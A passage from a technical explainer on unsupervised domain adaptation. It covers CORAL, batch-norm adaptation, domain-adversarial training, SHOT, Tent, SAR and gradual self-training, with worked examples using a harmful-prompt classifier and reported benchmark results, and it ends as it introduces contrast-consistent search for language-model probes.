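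*Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) applies the same idea during the training of a neural network. Training minimises the network's error on labelled source data plus a penalty, which *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives as ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²), where C_S and C_T are the source and target covariance matrices and d is the number of features. The numerator is the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' entries. Both versions match only the covariances of the two distributions, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges.

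### How CORAL+ and Kaldi divide a change in variance

PLDA, the speaker model from the previous section, needs separate within-speaker and across-speaker covariances. Retraining it on CORAL's transformed vectors has the same effect as transforming both source covariances with the matrix A = C_T^(1/2) C_S^(−1/2). *The CORAL+ Algorithm for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of PLDA* (2018) adapts the model this way, without the source recordings themselves, and adds a safeguard:

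1. Transform the source within covariance W and across covariance B into A W Aᵀ and A B Aᵀ.
2. Compare each transformed covariance with its original, using directions in which both are uncorrelated.
3. Keep the increases in variance and set the decreases to zero.
4. Add a fixed share of the increases to the source covariance. The paper uses a share of 0.8 for both W and B.

Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit, uses a different algorithm, which Wang and colleagues give. It compares the total covariances of source and target, again keeps only the increases, and adds one fixed share of them to the within covariance and another to the across covariance. The two shares add up to at most 1.

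The difference shows up even in one dimension. Suppose the source has a within-class variance of 1 and an across-class variance of 4, and the target has a total variance of 10. The Kaldi shares in this example are illustrative.

| Method | Within | Across | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, no adaptation | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| CORAL | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| CORAL+, share of 0.8 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 9 |
| Kaldi, 75% to within and 25% to across | 4.75 | 5.25 | 10 |

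CORAL and CORAL+ treat the change as a stretch, so the across-speaker variance stays four times the within-speaker variance. Kaldi, with these shares, attributes most of the change to recording conditions. The total variance of 10 fits either explanation. If the telephone lines have become noisier and the speakers vary as much as before, the true within-speaker and across-speaker variances are 6 and 4, and Kaldi comes closer. If the features have been stretched, the true variances are 2 and 8, and CORAL is exactly right.

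None of these methods changes the model if the total covariance stays the same. In the previous section's scalar example, the true within variance doubled from 1 to 2, but the total variance was 5 in both domains, so all three methods would have left the model unchanged.

CORAL+ lets variances grow but not shrink because a small target set can make the target look less varied than it is. Suppose a few speakers on similar phones produce a measured total variance of 2.5. CORAL would halve the source variances from 1 and 4 to 0.5 and 2, and the model would then treat an ordinary difference between two calls by one person as evidence of two speakers. CORAL+ would leave the variances unchanged. But it can't adapt to a target that really is less varied, for example because the lines are cleaner.

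### Gains in speaker verification

*The CORAL+ Algorithm* tested these methods on two NIST evaluations, using a model trained mostly on English and adapted with unlabelled recordings from the new conditions. The equal error rates (EERs) below are for embeddings reduced to 200 dimensions.

| Method | 2016: Cantonese and Tagalog | 2018: Tunisian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 9.94% | 7.47% |
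| Kaldi | 6.57% | 6.48% |
| CORAL | 6.31% | 6.42% |
| CORAL+, variances may shrink | 6.51% | 6.33% |
| CORAL+ | 6.30% | 5.80% |

All the methods helped, and they performed similarly on the 2016 data. Preventing variances from shrinking mattered more in 2018, when the unlabelled recordings covered a narrower range of speakers and channels. This is consistent with the reason for the rule, but the evidence comes from only two evaluations.

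*A Generalized Framework for Domain Adaptation of PLDA in Speaker Recognition* (Wang, Okabe and colleagues, 2020) combined CORAL+, Kaldi's method and several others into one formula. With a stronger embedding network, CORAL+ lowered the EER on 2018 data from 4.38% to 3.95% and NIST's detection cost by 13%. The 30.5% reduction in detection cost reported in the abstract comes from a different method, which interpolates with a model trained on labelled target recordings.

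The 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues extended the tests to three evaluations. CORAL+ lowered the EER from 5.84% to 4.01% on the 2016 data, from 6.18% to 4.31% on the 2018 data, and from 4.53% to 3.34% on the 2019 data. On the 2018 and 2019 data, it also beat a PLDA model trained on labelled target data, which had EERs of 4.52% and 4.04%. The labelled 2018 set covered only 188 speakers, compared with 4,322 in the source, so a well-trained source model and a total covariance estimated from unlabelled target data can work better than labels for a few speakers.

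Seemingly minor choices had large effects in these tests. Before PLDA, the system reduced the embeddings to 150 dimensions that separate speakers well. Choosing those dimensions from the original source vectors gave CORAL an EER of 4.03% on the 2016 data, but choosing them from the transformed vectors gave 5.67%, barely better than no adaptation. The researchers found the better order by comparing results on the labelled test sets. With heavy-tailed PLDA, a variant that allows for more outliers, CORAL raised the EER from 5.49% to 5.64%, while CORAL+ lowered it to 4.77%.

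### Batch normalisation in image classifiers

Many image classifiers already standardise features using *batch normalisation* layers, which subtract a mean from each channel (one feature measured across the whole image) and divide by a standard deviation. During training, these statistics come from the current batch of images. Afterwards, the network normally uses averages stored from the training data. Fog or blur changes the activations, so the stored statistics no longer centre and scale them correctly, and later layers receive values unlike those they were trained on.

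Recomputing the statistics on the target images requires no labels and no retraining. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) credits the idea to an earlier method called AdaBN. Because a small batch gives noisy statistics, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, mix them with the stored ones:

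mean = N/(N+n) × source mean + n/(N+n) × target mean

variance = N/(N+n) × source variance + n/(N+n) × target variance

The batch contains n target images, and the source statistics are weighted as if they came from N images. With N = 16, a batch of 8 gives the target a weight of one third, and a batch of 48 gives it three quarters. This is equivalent to the previous section's interpolation with α = n/(N+n), but here the target's weight rises automatically as the batch grows and its estimate becomes more reliable. Unlike CORAL, the method ignores correlations between channels, but it corrects every normalisation layer in the network.

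Schneider and colleagues tested this method on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to 50,000 photographs. They report the *mean corruption error*, which expresses a model's error relative to that of an older network, AlexNet. When they computed the statistics from all 50,000 images with the same corruption, the mean corruption error of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%.

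Very few images were enough to get most of the gain. Batches of 8 lowered the error to 65.0. Even a single image lowered it to 71.4 with N = 16, because the layers also average over all positions in an image. Without the source statistics (N = 0), about 8 images were needed to beat the unadapted network, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32 images. For batches of fewer than 32, the researchers recommend an N between 8 and 128. They chose N for the small batches using labelled images with four corruptions that were not in the test.

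All 25 networks in a standard library improved, typically by around 10 points. But each batch contained only one kind of corruption at one strength, as a camera might record during a sandstorm. When the researchers shuffled the corruptions, adaptation reduced the ordinary error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because a single mean and variance can't correct fog in one image and noise in the next.

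Adaptation also did little or nothing to help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. For one architecture, it lowered the mean corruption error from 66.6 to 56.7 when the network was trained on ImageNet alone, but only from 51.7 to 51.6 when it was first pretrained on the Instagram images. For the largest network, it raised the error from 45.7 to 47.3. Transformers, including most language models, usually normalise each input on its own and store no batch statistics, so the method does not apply to them directly.

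### Domain-adversarial training

Two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still look quite different. Domain-adversarial training tries to match them completely. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, credit the standard version to Ganin and co-authors (2016). It trains three networks together:

- A feature network turns each input into a feature vector z.
- A label classifier predicts the class from z and learns from the labelled source data.
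- A domain classifier predicts from z whether the input came from the source or the target.

The domain classifier minimises its own loss. The feature network and label classifier minimise

label loss on the source − c × domain loss

The number c sets how strongly the feature network is trained to make the domain classifier fail. If the training data contain equal numbers of source and target inputs, the best possible domain classifier assigns z a probability of p_target(z) / (p_source(z) + p_target(z)) of coming from the target. That probability is 50% for every z only if the source and target distributions of z are identical. Reweighting uses the same kind of classifier to set the weights of the source examples while keeping the features fixed, whereas domain-adversarial training changes the features until all those weights would be 1.

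This is a stronger form of matching, but it still ignores which target inputs belong to which class. In the counterexample from Zhao and colleagues in the second section, the source and target feature distributions matched perfectly, but the classifier mislabeled every target input.

### When the class proportions change

Suppose a classifier uses one feature, which is normally distributed with variance 1 in each class. Its mean is +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative inputs. The classes are equally common in the source, so the best boundary is 0, and the classifier gets about 16% of each class wrong. In the target, 90% of inputs are positive, but the feature has the same distribution within each class, so the old boundary still has an error of about 16%.

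The source mean is 0, and the target mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Matching the means subtracts 0.8 from every target input, which is equivalent to moving the boundary up from 0 to 0.8. The classifier then misses 42% of positive inputs and wrongly flags 4% of negative ones, so its error is 0.9 × 42% + 0.1 × 4%, or about 38%. This moves the boundary in the wrong direction, because the best boundary is at −1.1, where the error is 7%. The label-shift correction from the third section finds that boundary.

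Matching the variances as well would not help, because rescaling the inputs around their mean leaves the boundary at 0.8. Matching the variances without the means would do no harm in this example. With several features, however, class proportions also affect the covariance. In this example, the part of the variance due to the distance between the two classes falls from 1 to 0.36, and CORAL would correct for that drop as if the new conditions had caused it.

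Perfect domain-adversarial matching has the same problem. Its source and target error rates must add up to at least 40% here, by the argument about class proportions in the second section.

Garg and colleagues found this weakness across many methods. They built 560 source-target pairs from 14 datasets and varied the target's class proportions by resampling. Domain-adversarial training, batch-normalisation adaptation and several other methods often helped when the proportions changed only slightly. When the proportions changed a lot, nearly all the methods did worse on the image datasets than a classifier trained only on source data. The exception was Noisy Student, which learns from its own predictions.

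### A 2026 test on audio deepfakes

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations*, Thani, Singh and Singh (2026) used CORAL to adapt a detector of synthetic speech between two datasets, ASVspoof 2019 and Fake-or-Real. Wav2Vec 2.0, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech, turned each recording into 1,024 features. After four processing steps, a logistic regression classified the recording as real or fake. The table shows the results as the researchers added the steps one by one, training on ASVspoof and testing on Fake-or-Real.

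| Step added | What it does | Accuracy | AUROC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uses the raw features | 52.0% | 0.564 | 48.1% |
| Power transformation | Makes each feature's distribution closer to a bell curve | 54.5% | 0.591 | 45.6% |
| Feature selection | Keeps the 512 features that best separate real from fake in the source | 58.0% | 0.623 | 42.1% |
| Joint principal component analysis | Keeps 256 directions in which the combined data vary most | 59.5% | 0.638 | 40.6% |
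| CORAL | Matches the covariances | 62.7% | 0.696 | 37.4% |

The 10.7-point improvement held across ten random splits of the data, but the detector was still poor. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the full system reached 94.8% on ASVspoof and 96.2% on Fake-or-Real.

CORAL contributed 3.2 points of accuracy and the joint analysis 1.5, so the two steps that explicitly combine source and target data account for less than half of the gain. The other steps may improve the classifier in general, since the full system also raised accuracy within ASVspoof from 89.3%. CORAL's contribution is a little uncertain because the text gives its reduction in EER as 5.7 points, while the table gives 3.2. The printed formula also multiplies the matrices in an order that does not generally produce the target covariance, although this could be a misprint.

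In the other direction, from Fake-or-Real to ASVspoof, accuracy was 63.6%. The researchers counted 9,005 fake and 1,002 real recordings in ASVspoof, so a detector that always answered "fake" would be right 90% of the time. The AUROC of 0.646 is more informative and shows that the detector only weakly separated fake recordings from real ones. Half of the Fake-or-Real recordings are fake, so the class proportions differ between the datasets by as much as in the example above. The researchers gave both classes equal weight when training the classifier, but this does not remove the imbalance from the target covariance that CORAL copies. They did not measure how much of the remaining error the imbalance causes.

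### Matching each class separately

One alternative is *class-conditional matching*, which matches positive source inputs with positive target inputs, and negative with negative. In the example with classes at +1 and −1, the class means are the same in both domains, so matching with the correct labels would leave the boundary at 0. Without target labels, the developer has to go back to using the source classifier's predictions as pseudo-labels.

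In a simple version, the source classifier labels 77% of the target inputs as positive. These inputs have a mean of 1.27, and the rest have a mean of −0.81. If the developer resamples the target so that both groups are equally large, its mean becomes 0.23. Matching that mean to the source moves the boundary to 0.23 and gives an error of 21%, much lower than 38% but still higher than with no adaptation. The predictions near the boundary are often wrong, and most of the inputs labelled negative are really positive. Repeating the procedure moves the boundary further, to 0.38 and then 0.48.

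Garg and colleagues combine such resampling with the correction for class proportions from the third section. In the example, after one round of resampling, the adapted classifier's flags give an estimated positive share of 81%. Correcting for that share moves the boundary to −0.49 and lowers the error to about 9%. In their benchmark, the combination often raised the accuracy of existing methods by 2 to 10 points when class proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than 0.5 points when they did not.

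On tabular data such as census records, the best method on average was a domain-adversarial network whose domain classifier also uses the class predictions, combined with both corrections. For text, the best method was a classifier trained only on source data, with its output corrected for the estimated class proportions. The text result comes from a single dataset, CivilComments, in which online comments are labeled as toxic or not, but it suggests that a developer adapting a text classifier should try the simple correction before matching features.

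Class-conditional matching assumes that the source classifier is right often enough for its predicted groups to correspond to the true classes. It also assumes that every target class has a similar class in the source. A new kind of harmful prompt might not have one, and matching could then move its features towards those of the harmless prompts it most resembles.

The first assumption fails when the new conditions move the features a long way. Suppose the classes remain equally common but a new microphone adds 3 to every input, so that the classes are centred on 4 and 2. The source classifier then labels about 99% of inputs as positive, so almost none are left to match with the negative class. Matching the overall means fully corrects this shift and brings the error back from 49% to 16%. An operator therefore needs to know whether the conditions or the class proportions have changed more.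 Records of a new microphone, or of a sudden rise in fraud attempts, may show this better than the features do.

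## Learning from the model's own predictions on target data

Class-conditional matching uses the source classifier's predictions to decide which target inputs to compare with which source inputs. *Self-training* trains the classifier on those predictions.

The evaluator from the second section scores harmless prompts around 2 and harmful ones around 6, with a threshold of 4. If new conditions add 1 to every score, the groups move to 3 and 7. The old threshold still separates them, so every pseudo-label is correct, and retraining can move the threshold to 5, halfway between the groups. Clustering alone cannot identify which group is harmful, but self-training uses the source classifier to label the groups and the target data to adjust the boundary between them.

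If the new conditions add 3 instead, the old threshold labels every prompt harmful, and retraining on those labels teaches the classifier to flag everything. Like class-conditional matching, self-training therefore needs a source classifier that already labels most of the target data correctly. Self-training also relies on the cluster assumption.

### SHOT: a frozen classifier with a new feature extractor

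Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, developed *source hypothesis transfer* (SHOT) for developers who have a trained network but not its training data. They divide the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier head, which turns the features into a probability for each of K classes. SHOT keeps the head fixed and retrains the extractor until the head can classify target images confidently:

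1. Train the source network with *label smoothing*, which sets the correct class's training target slightly above 90% and divides the rest equally among the other classes. This encourages each class to form a tight group of features.
2. Freeze the head, and use the source extractor as the starting point for the target extractor.
3. For each class, average the features of all target images, weighting each image by its predicted probability of belonging to that class. The result is the class's *centroid*.
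4. Give each image the label of its nearest centroid, measured by the angle between the feature vectors. Recompute the centroids from these labels, then assign the labels again.
5. Train the extractor to minimise the loss below, where b sets the weight of the last term.

loss = average entropy − entropy of the average prediction + b × pseudo-label loss

The *entropy* of a prediction is H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the probability of class k. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when all K classes are equally likely. Minimising the first term makes each prediction confident. The second term, which Liang and colleagues call the diversity term, keeps the predictions spread across the classes. The pseudo-label loss is the negative natural log of the probability the network gives an image's pseudo-label.

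The centroids can correct some of the source classifier's mistakes. Suppose an image belongs to the second of five classes, but the network gives the classes probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Minimising entropy alone would tend to push the first class's probability towards 100%. If the image's features are closest to the second class's centroid, the pseudo-label pulls the prediction towards the correct class. This fails if most of the images that determine the second centroid belong to another class.

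On Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles, Liang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 67.6% for the best earlier method. Variants of SHOT also improved on earlier results when the target lacked some of the source classes (from 71.8% to 79.3%) and when it contained new classes (from 69.5% to 72.8%).

The diversity term can reduce accuracy when some classes are rare. Suppose 10% of prompts are harmful and a classifier labels every prompt correctly with complete confidence. The first two terms of the loss then sum to −0.33. A classifier that confidently flags half of the prompts gets −0.69, which counts as better because it is lower, even though at least 40% of its answers are wrong. Only the pseudo-labels can counteract this pressure to predict each class equally often.

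### Tent: minimising entropy during use

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, minimise entropy alone and adjust less than 1% of the network's parameters. Their method starts with the batch normalisation from the previous section, using only the statistics of the current target batch. A normalisation layer also multiplies each standardised channel by a scale γ and adds a shift β, both learned in training:

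output = γ × (input − batch mean) / batch standard deviation + β

Tent continues to adjust γ and β on the target data:

γ ← γ − r × ∂H/∂γ

β ← β − r × ∂H/∂β

Here r is the learning rate and H is the average entropy of the batch's predictions. By default, the network outputs its predictions for a batch before updating γ and β, so the update affects only later batches. The method needs no source data and no change to the original training.

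This should work because confident predictions are more often correct, as Wang and colleagues confirmed on corrupted photographs. The table gives error rates at the strongest level of corruption on two sets of small photographs, one with 10 classes and the other with 100.

| Method | 10 classes (CIFAR-10-C) | 100 classes (CIFAR-100-C) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Target batch statistics only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
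| Training on confident pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

With 10 classes, the batch statistics accounted for 23.5 of the 26.5 points of improvement, and minimising entropy added the other 3. On ImageNet-C, the larger collection from the previous section, Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for batch statistics alone.

Tent also helped a network trained on photographs of house numbers to read handwritten digits. The error fell from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the target data and to 8.2% after ten. For a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Two methods that trained on source and target data together instead lowered it to 45.5% and 38.7%. The labelled source data probably kept those methods from reinforcing the network's own mistakes.

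### How a mistake becomes a training signal

Entropy minimisation can make a classifier worse. Let p be the probability that a prompt is harmful and z = ln(p / (1 − p)) its log-odds, so z is positive when the classifier flags the prompt. The derivative of the entropy with respect to z is −z p(1 − p). Lowering the entropy therefore moves z further from zero, which makes the classifier more confident in its current prediction even if that prediction is wrong.

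Suppose that adaptation can change only a shift β, which adds the same amount to the log-odds of every prompt.

| Prompt | True label | Log-odds at first | Probability of harm at first | Probability after β rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | 2 | 88% | 99% |
| B | Harmful | 1 | 73% | 98% |
| C | Harmless | 1 | 73% | 98% |
| D | Harmless | −1 | 27% | 88% |

The classifier initially misclassifies only prompt C, and training on its pseudo-labels would treat C as a harmful example. A confidence threshold could not remove C without also removing B, because the classifier is equally confident about both.

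Minimising entropy has a similar effect. Prompts A, B and C push β up and D pushes it down, so β rises. Once it has risen by 1, D's log-odds cross zero and D starts to push β up as well. By the time β has risen by 3, the average entropy has fallen from 0.53 to 0.15, but the classifier flags all four prompts and gets only two right. The entropy keeps falling towards zero as β rises further, so monitoring the loss would not reveal the errors.

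Wang and colleagues recognised that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign 100% probability to the most probable class. They expected that optimising shared parameters over whole batches would prevent this. In the example, the classifier still ends up giving every input the same label even though the parameter is shared.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, observed this *collapse* in a network with 1,000 classes. Under strong noise, Tent led the network to predict the same class for every image, but under moderate noise the network stayed stable. The gradients grew sharply before the collapse, then fell almost to zero. A collapsed classifier does not recover because the p(1 − p) in the derivative is close to zero when p is close to 0 or 1, so later inputs barely change the parameters.

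SHOT's diversity term would prevent the collapse here. For the four prompts, the average entropy minus the entropy of the average prediction rises from −0.12 to −0.02 after the shift, so flagging everything raises the loss.

### Small batches, sorted streams and long deployments

In standard tests, Tent receives large batches of images in random order. Niu and colleagues tested it under other conditions, using the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 with batch normalisation was 18.0% accurate without adaptation. With Tent, its accuracy fell to 2.1% when images arrived sorted by class, and to 0.1% when they arrived one at a time, which is no better than guessing randomly among 1,000 classes.

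Much of this comes from the batch statistics. They are noisy when computed from a single image and misleading when the batch contains only dogs, because subtracting the batch mean removes some of what distinguishes dogs from other classes. Mixing in the source statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did, reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them.

Some networks avoid the problem by standardising each image separately, using *group normalisation* or *layer normalisation*. Tent can still adjust the scales and shifts in these networks. On images sorted by class, it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation from 30.6% to 22.0%, but raised the accuracy of a vision transformer with layer normalisation from 29.9% to 47.3%.

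Even the transformer's results varied greatly with the corruption. Accuracy rose from 29.1% to 54.4% under defocus blur but fell from 6.7% to 1.4% under shot noise, which resembles the graininess of low-light photographs. Low starting accuracy did not always lead to failure, since accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 9.4% to 32.7%. Even an operator who knew the starting accuracy could not have used it to predict which of these streams would fail.

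Sorted inputs are also risky for methods that don't use batch statistics. If a hundred harmful prompts arrive in a row and the classifier flags most of them, nearly every update pushes β up. The harmless prompts that follow then get higher scores than they would have before those updates.

Such errors have more time to build up in a long deployment. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that adapt one model through a sequence of changing conditions. In the usual test on CIFAR-10-C, a network meets 15 corruptions one after another. Its average error is 43.5% without adaptation and 20.7% after one pass with Tent, about the same as the 20.4% from batch statistics alone. After ten passes without a reset, Tent's error can exceed 50%, which is worse than not adapting the model.

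### Filtering inputs and stabilising updates

Niu and colleagues traced the collapse partly to a few inputs with very large gradients. Their method SAR, first published in 2023, makes three changes to Tent:

- It skips inputs whose entropy is above 40% of the maximum, because these tend to be unreliable and some have large gradients.
- Before each update, it finds the small change to the parameters that would raise the entropy most, and computes the gradient there. Such *sharpness-aware* updates favour parameter values at which a noisy step changes the predictions little.
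- It restores the original parameters if the running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously low.

The 2025 extension, SAR², also monitors the features. It keeps a running centroid for each predicted class, which works even if inputs arrive one at a time, and adds two penalties. The first is high when different features carry the same information. The second is high when the classifier confidently assigns the average of all the class centroids to one class, because a balanced classifier should be unable to assign that average to any class. Each class contributes one centroid however often it occurs, so unlike SHOT's diversity term, this penalty does not push the predictions towards equal class frequencies.

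The table gives average accuracies under the strongest corruptions. The ResNet-50 uses group normalisation.

| Stream | Network | No adaptation | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 21.5% | 34.5% | 53.8% |
| One image at a time | Transformer | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| Sorted by class | ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 22.0% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Sorted by class | Transformer | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% | 64.6% |
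| 15 corruptions mixed | ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| 15 corruptions mixed | Transformer | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% | 61.2% |

SAR did better than no adaptation in all six cases. But when the ResNet-50 adapted to the corruptions one after another without a reset, on class-sorted images, SAR's average accuracy was 27.4%, below the unadapted network's 30.6%. SAR² reached 49.3%. It also used learning rates four to five times higher than SAR's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties, although each penalty helped when the researchers tested it separately. Processing 50,000 images took 226 seconds with SAR², 115 with SAR and 110 with Tent.

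Filtering by entropy removes uncertain inputs but leaves confident mistakes. In the four-prompt example, a filter strict enough to exclude prompt C would leave only prompt A. Adapting to A alone would increase β even faster relative to batch size.

### Averaging over time and starting again

CoTTA, a 2022 method that Maharana and colleagues credit with starting research on continual test-time adaptation, uses two copies of the network. The *student* learns from pseudo-labels, which are the probabilities that the *teacher* gives to each class. After every batch, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

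new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

One bad batch therefore has little effect on the pseudo-labels. When the source model is unsure about an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of it. After each update it also resets a small random selection of the student's parameters to their source values, which limits how far the student can drift.

On its own, averaging only delays a persistent error. After 1,000 batches, the original parameters make up 0.999^1000, or about 37%, of the teacher, and the rest comes from successive students. If those students all favour one class, the teacher will too. The resets counter this by repeatedly pulling the model back to the source. In the survey's CIFAR-10-C results, CoTTA has an error of 16.2% after one pass, compared with 20.7% for Tent, and remains stable over ten passes.

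The best averaging rate depends on the shift. In *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Roy, Moulick and colleagues (2026) used a similar method and varied the teacher's weight on its old parameters from 0.8 to 0.999. A high weight gave lower errors under severe corruption, but the choice hardly mattered under mild corruption. They propose setting the weight from the student's entropy, so that the teacher changes faster when the student is confident, and resetting the teacher when the entropy falls below a threshold.

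This rule treats low entropy as a good sign and very low entropy as a sign of collapse. A student that is starting to collapse becomes more confident, so the teacher follows it faster until entropy falls low enough to trigger the reset. The method therefore depends on a well-chosen threshold, and the obvious way to choose it would be to use target labels, which are unavailable in this setting.

The simplest remedy is to restore the source model at regular intervals. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RDumb*, on a long stream of images in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another. Resetting matched or beat the more elaborate methods they compared it with, most of which eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. A reset discards useful adaptation along with the errors, so this result suggests that the other methods gained little from retaining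 their adaptation for longer. The later SAR² remained stable without any resets in its own tests, which used a different benchmark.

### Gradual self-training

When the conditions change slowly, a classifier can adapt in small steps. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) studied this in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. Their method labels the first batch of target data with the source classifier, trains a new classifier on those labels, uses the new one to label the next batch, and so on.

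The evaluator from the start of this discussion shows why the small steps matter. Suppose scores within each group vary by at most 0.5 from the group's centre, and the conditions raise every score by 1 each month for three months.

| Month | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | Threshold used for labelling | Threshold after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.5 to 2.5 | 5.5 to 6.5 | | 4 |
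| 1 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 6.5 to 7.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 7.5 to 8.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 8.5 to 9.5 | 6 | 7 |

Every pseudo-label is correct, and the final threshold separates the two groups perfectly. An operator who skipped the first two months would label the third month's data with the threshold of 4 and flag every prompt. The total shift is 3 in both cases, but the gradual approach works because each step is smaller than the *margin*, the distance of 1.5 between the current threshold and the nearest scores.

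Kumar, Ma and Liang proved a bound on the final error of gradual adaptation when each shift is small relative to the margin, in settings where adapting directly to the last domain can fail completely. The bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, because mistakes in one round become training labels in the next. The guarantee is therefore weak for long sequences, although the actual error may grow more slowly. In their experiments, gradual steps also gave higher accuracy on rotated digits and on portraits taken over many years.

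Their analysis also shows that self-training needs hard labels, such as "harmful", instead of the classifier's own probabilities. A classifier already reproduces its own probabilities perfectly, so training it to do so changes nothing. Self-training also needs *regularisation*, a penalty on complexity, for a similar reason. In the first month, the old threshold of 4 already fits every pseudo-label, and only a preference for a wide margin moves it to 5.

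The operator must have collected data as conditions changed and kept it in order. A sudden change, such as a new microphone, may provide no intermediate data. Adapting in small steps also doesn't protect the model if someone chooses inputs to move its decision boundary.

In *Semantic Bridging Domains*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) order target images by the model's confidence when the images have no order in time. They treat the images with the lowest prediction entropy as a stand-in for the source, correct their features using a general pretrained network, and then align the remaining images with them. They report a 5.2% improvement over the best earlier method when adapting from video-game street scenes to real ones. The theory of gradual self-training does not directly apply, because images the model is confident about are not necessarily halfway between source and target.

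### Benchmarks and transformers

Maharana and colleagues find that methods that use a teacher network and a student network usually perform best, and recommend them when there is enough memory for both. RMT, one such method, has an error rate of 13.9% on the CIFAR-10-C sequence. On ImageNet-C, its error rate is 54.8%, compared with 82.0% for the unadapted network. Their survey takes its figures from the original papers and earlier comparisons, so small gaps between methods may reflect differences in how researchers ran the tests.

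The benchmarks are also narrow. The usual protocol presents the same 15 artificial corruptions in a fixed order, at the highest severity, and never introduces a new class. Maharana and colleagues attribute part of RMT's success to the large random batches of 200 images in this protocol. Results are generally worse when conditions change unpredictably, and only some papers report results for that setting.

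Minimising entropy can help a transformer by adjusting the scales and shifts in layer normalisation. In tests by Niu and colleagues, Tent raised a transformer's accuracy on class-sorted images by about 17 points this way. This result qualifies the survey's conclusion that batch-normalisation methods reliably fail on transformers. The survey based that conclusion partly on a test of labelling regions of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, where Tent lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions from 56.7% without adaptation to 54.2%.

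### Evidence from audio and language

Methods that work on photographs can fail on sound. In *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*, Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025) converted recordings of spoken words into images of their frequencies over time, then added the noise of dishwashing, an exercise bike or a running tap. On SpeechCommands, a dataset covering 30 spoken words, Tent and test-time training both raised the error under all three kinds of noise. Test-time training adapts a network by giving it an extra task that needs no labels, which here was detecting whether a recording had been shifted in time.

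Shao and colleagues also tested CoNMix, which combines a variant of entropy minimisation, centroid-based pseudo-labels like SHOT's, and a loss that favours consistent answers for altered copies of an input. The original version also increased the error on SpeechCommands. The researchers removed one loss at a time and found that the pseudo-labels caused the increase. After they changed the pseudo-label loss, CoNMix did better than the unadapted model on every dataset and kind of noise. On spoken digits, its error was 5.31% with moderate exercise-bike noise and 12.75% with louder noise from a running tap.

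This is good evidence that self-training can do harm outside vision, but weaker evidence for the remedy. The researchers chose different losses for the two datasets after seeing errors that they could detect only with labels. CoNMix also used a transformer and adapted to the whole test set at once, while Tent used a ResNet-50 and adapted to a stream, so the methods differed in more than their losses.

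Maharana and colleagues note that text has no standard benchmark comparable to ImageNet-C. They also describe TTRL (2025), a related method for language models that samples several answers to an unlabelled question and uses reinforcement learning to favour the most common one. TTRL produced strong gains on mathematics benchmarks, but each test used one fixed kind of task. Majority voting can remove occasional errors, but if most of the sampled answers share the same mistake, training makes that mistake more likely.

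An operator who can access an evaluator only through a commercial interface cannot update its parameters. Some methods change the inputs or correct the outputs instead, but Maharana and colleagues found none that adapts such a model both effectively and cheaply without labels.

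## What clusters capture in language-model probes and judges

Clustering and self-training work best when the main division in the target data is between the classes. But a language model's activations vary with a text's topic, tone and language as well as with its truth or harmfulness. A method that looks for the clearest division without labels may separate texts by any of these.

*Unsupervised elicitation* aims to extract a language model's own judgement on questions that people cannot label reliably. Many of its methods use only unlabelled target data, so their failures show what target inputs alone cannot provide.

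### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Burns and co-authors introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains a probe to separate true claims from false ones without labels:

1. Write each claim in two versions, one that ends by calling it true and one that ends by calling it false. Exactly one version is correct.
2. Record the language model's activations at the end of each version.
3. Subtract the average "true" activation from all the "true" versions, and the average "false" activation from all the "false" versions.
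4. Train a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being correct, by minimising the loss below, averaged over all claims.

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

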